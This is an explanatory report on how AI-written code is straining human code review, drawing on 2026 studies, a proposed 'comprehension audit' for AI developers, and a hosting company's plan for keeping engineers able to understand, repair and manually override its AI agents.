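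Engineers who no longer write the code can still learn about it by reviewing it. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied what happened to reviews at a mid-sized software company, using data on 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests between January 2024 and April 2026. A pull request is a proposed change to the code, which somebody else normally reviews before it is merged. In June 2025 the company's chief technology officer asked engineers to double, within a year, the number of pull requests they merged.

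The company reached its target after ten months. The average number of pull requests per active developer rose from 21.2 a month to 44.3, and the typical pull request also became larger. The total number of pull requests grew by a factor of 3.1, but the number of reviewers grew by a factor of only 1.5, so the average reviewer had about twice as many to review.

| Share of pull requests with | Before | April 2026 |
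|---|---|---|
| Any human review | 89% | 68% |
| A human review with a written comment | About 39% | About 21% |
| Only silent human approval | About 50% | About 50% |
| An automated AI review | About 19% | About 84% |

The median reviewer continued to comment on about three pull requests a month, while the number they approved without comment roughly doubled. The share of pull requests that no person reviewed rose from 11% to 32%, and the total number of pull requests tripled. If both increases are measured from early 2025, about nine times as many changes were merged without human review.

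Quality didn't fall in any way that He and colleagues could measure. The share of pull requests that reversed an earlier one declined slightly, and developers weren't especially likely to follow an AI-written change with a bug fix. This is some evidence that the company could do without the lost reviews. But He and colleagues warn that these measures miss many defects, as well as outages and code that is hard to maintain. They also point out that reviews spread knowledge among coworkers, so a company that loses reviews could end up with far fewer people who know how its software works, even if it has no more bugs than before.

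This company gave its engineers unlimited AI tools, so it may not be typical. Other studies suggest the same, though their evidence is weaker. In *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026), 77.8% of 239 survey respondents said they had more pull requests to review since AI-written ones became common. *On Autopilot?* (2026) found that in open-source projects, most pull requests that people made with AI closed without an explicit review. Contributors who owned little of the code got these changes through faster and with less scrutiny than core members did. *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026) reports that 79% of developers had used AI themselves to understand a pull request or guide their review.

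Suppose a hosting company promises its insurer that engineers approve every database change. An engineer who clicks "approve" 200 times an hour keeps that promise but has too little time to check each change, so the insurer should worry about approvals given without comment.

### An oral examination for engineers

*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026) proposes testing directly whether people understand the work they approve. The audits are meant for leading AI developers, preferably with auditors from outside organizations who already work inside the company. Each audit covers one "contribution", such as a new dataset or a change to how the company trains a model. Whoever directed the work and accepted the result has to answer for it, even if AI agents did nearly all of it in hundreds of separate runs.

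Auditors choose some contributions at random and others because of warning signs, such as a team that produces three times as much code while its reviewers write fewer comments. If a quarter of contributions would fail an audit, 17 random audits have a 99% chance of finding at least one failure. If only 5% would fail, the chance drops to 58%, so warning signs matter more.

The auditors first read the team's code, test results and records of decisions without telling the team. They then call a meeting at short notice, so that nobody has time to catch up. For up to about 90 minutes, the engineers explain what the contribution does, why they designed it that way and how it can fail. They can use AI to find a file but not to analyse it or produce an answer. They must also say if they learned something only after approving the work. Every important aspect needs at least one engineer who knows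 it, but no single engineer has to know everything.

| Required understanding | What it covers | What the team has to show |
|---|---|---|
| Deep | Architecture and design, the software's behaviour, the process followed | At least one person can answer any question properly |
| Familiarity | Main findings, analysis of results | Good familiarity and reasonable care |
| Limited | Inside of the model, root causes of its behaviour | No more than the industry generally knows |

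The last row makes the proposal workable because engineers only have to explain what somebody could understand with enough effort, not what is opaque to everyone.

A team can pass, pass on condition that it fills a minor gap by a deadline, or fail. A team with even one critical gap fails. It then stops developing the contribution, and the company can't release anything that depends on it, even internally, until the auditors confirm that the team has fixed the problem. An appeal doesn't lift these restrictions. After repeated failures, the company suspends the unit's right to release anything and rolls back affected releases. The company doesn't punish individual engineers, because fear would encourage them to hide what they don't know.

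Bodkin and colleagues illustrate a failure with an invented case, written with the help of an AI model. A team's software tests many versions of a model and automatically promotes the best one. The team leader describes the design well and says that the software excludes any run that stops early. When an auditor asks to see where this happens, a colleague finds that the software fills in the missing scores with the median of the completed runs. Every pull request had passed review, yet an unfinished run could have won, and nobody present knows whether one has.

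### What the open-source figures show

Bodkin and colleagues analysed pull requests from 2,135 open-source repositories belonging to 224 organisations working on AI, to show that people are paying less attention. They compared the first quarter of 2024 with the nine months to June 2026. By the end, at least 17% of pull requests contained traces of AI use, and regular contributors were submitting a median of 183% more code.

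The share of merged pull requests that a person had reviewed changed little. It stayed near 80% for those without traces of AI. For those with traces, it was typically about eight percentage points lower, but this gap disappears when the largest projects are given less weight. The share dropped clearly only for 42 accounts that submit very large numbers of pull requests, apparently with automation. People reviewed about half of their pull requests in early 2024 and 20% in June 2026.

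Reviewers' comments per 1,000 lines of code fell much more, to 36% of their early 2024 level by June 2026 for pull requests with traces of AI and 46% for the others. Bodkin and colleagues think this suggests declining attention. But their monthly figures imply that the average reviewed pull request without traces of AI grew from about 370 lines to 600, while comments on it fell only from about 1.4 to 1.1. Most of the decline therefore comes from larger pull requests. Reviewers seem to be giving each one nearly as much attention as before, but spreading it over many more lines. This is still concerning, but it suggests that part of the remedy is to make changes smaller.

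### Cost, gaming and repair

Nobody has yet tried a comprehension audit at an AI company. Bodkin and colleagues propose a pilot of 22 audits over three months, which would take two full-time auditors about 1,000 hours (45 for each contribution) and the company's staff about 150, not counting the auditors' introduction to the company. A leading AI developer could easily afford this, but few auditors have enough expertise. The pilot would also show little about how common failures are. If all 22 teams passed, up to 13% of contributions could still be failures (at 95% confidence). Bodkin and colleagues concede that clean results could mean either that the staff understand their work or that the audits don't detect gaps in their understanding.

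Short notice makes last-minute study harder, but a team could still game the audit by assigning one person to read AI-written summaries and answer questions. Follow-up questions should reveal whether that person's understanding is shallow. If the person has studied the code well enough to answer every question, the company has the understanding that the audit was meant to ensure, at least until that person leaves. Bodkin and colleagues suggest giving the remaining staff about two months to recover the lost knowledge of an important system.

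Pressure from colleagues may be harder to prevent. The rules protect an engineer who gives a wrong answer, but that answer could delay a release that hundreds of people have been working on.

Being able to explain a design also doesn't prove that a person could repair it. In a second invented case, an engineer repeats a test that gave a strange result, gets a normal one and reports only that. He can't justify leaving out the first result, but he passes because he understands what he did. Bodkin and colleagues deliberately separate understanding from good judgement so that a failure always means the same thing. As a result, a pass isn't evidence that the work is correct.

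The interview includes questions about failures and unusual cases, which come close to debugging, but the engineers never have to find a fault that somebody has hidden, under time pressure and with misleading symptoms. An engineer who can explain a system may still be unable to repair it. The AI agents that Clark and colleagues tested had the opposite weakness, often repairing problems they had misdiagnosed. In Shen and Tamkin's experiment, the AI users did worst at debugging. A better examination would also have auditors plant a fault in a test copy of the system and watch the team look for it without AI.

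### What the hosting company has to understand

The law gives the company little guidance on how much its staff should know. Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires the makers of high-risk systems to design them so that the people overseeing them can understand their abilities and limits. As Bodkin and colleagues note, the Act doesn't specify well how much understanding this means. Like the Act's logging duty, this requirement won't apply before December 2027 and probably won't cover the hosting company's agents. Some industries go further and test their operators. In the United States, for instance, nuclear reactor operators need a licence, but the physics of reactors is well understood.

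The company can decide for itself by asking what would happen if a part failed and nobody understood it.

| Part of the system | What the company needs | How it can check |
|---|---|---|
| Backup checker, rollback software, circuit breaker, agents' permissions | At least two people who can explain and repair it | Interview and a planted fault |
| Playbook and other instructions | Someone who can give the reason for every line | Interview |
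| Routine changes that are small and easy to undo | A good record with the current model | Counts of failures and corrections |
| The model's weights | Knowledge of how the model tends to fail, and limits on what it can do | Tests, incident records and a readable rule for dangerous actions |
| Restoring a shop, undoing settings, switching off the agents | People who can do it by hand | Regular drills |

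The first row needs two people because one may be on holiday. The parts in this row limit the damage when an agent goes wrong, so the company can't ask the agents to explain them at that moment. If there are twelve such parts and instructions, one interview a month would cover each once a year. At the pilot's rate of 45 hours per interview, that would take about a third of an auditor's working year, and probably less, because these programs are much simpler than an AI developer's research.

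A track record is enough for the third row because a mistake there does little harm. If an agent picks a poor memory setting for one shop and the software reverses it within a minute, the company loses little by not knowing why the agent chose it. The same record wouldn't justify letting the agent change 1,000 shops at once.

For the last row, the engineers need access that doesn't depend on the agents or the systems they manage, in case the automation blocks itself as Amazon's did in October 2025. They would need a printed list of emergency contacts, passwords stored outside those systems, and a way to reach the backups if the usual control program is down.

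The engineers also need practice. If each of the ten restores a test shop by hand four times a year, at two hours a time, the drills take 80 hours a year. Over five years, each engineer then gets 20 chances to practise, compared with the one that the company's incidents would provide. The drills should include faults the engineers haven't seen before, since someone who has memorised one procedure may not know what to do when the real failure is different. If the engineers can't restore the shop within the time promised to customers, the company should reduce what its agents can do alone until the engineers can.
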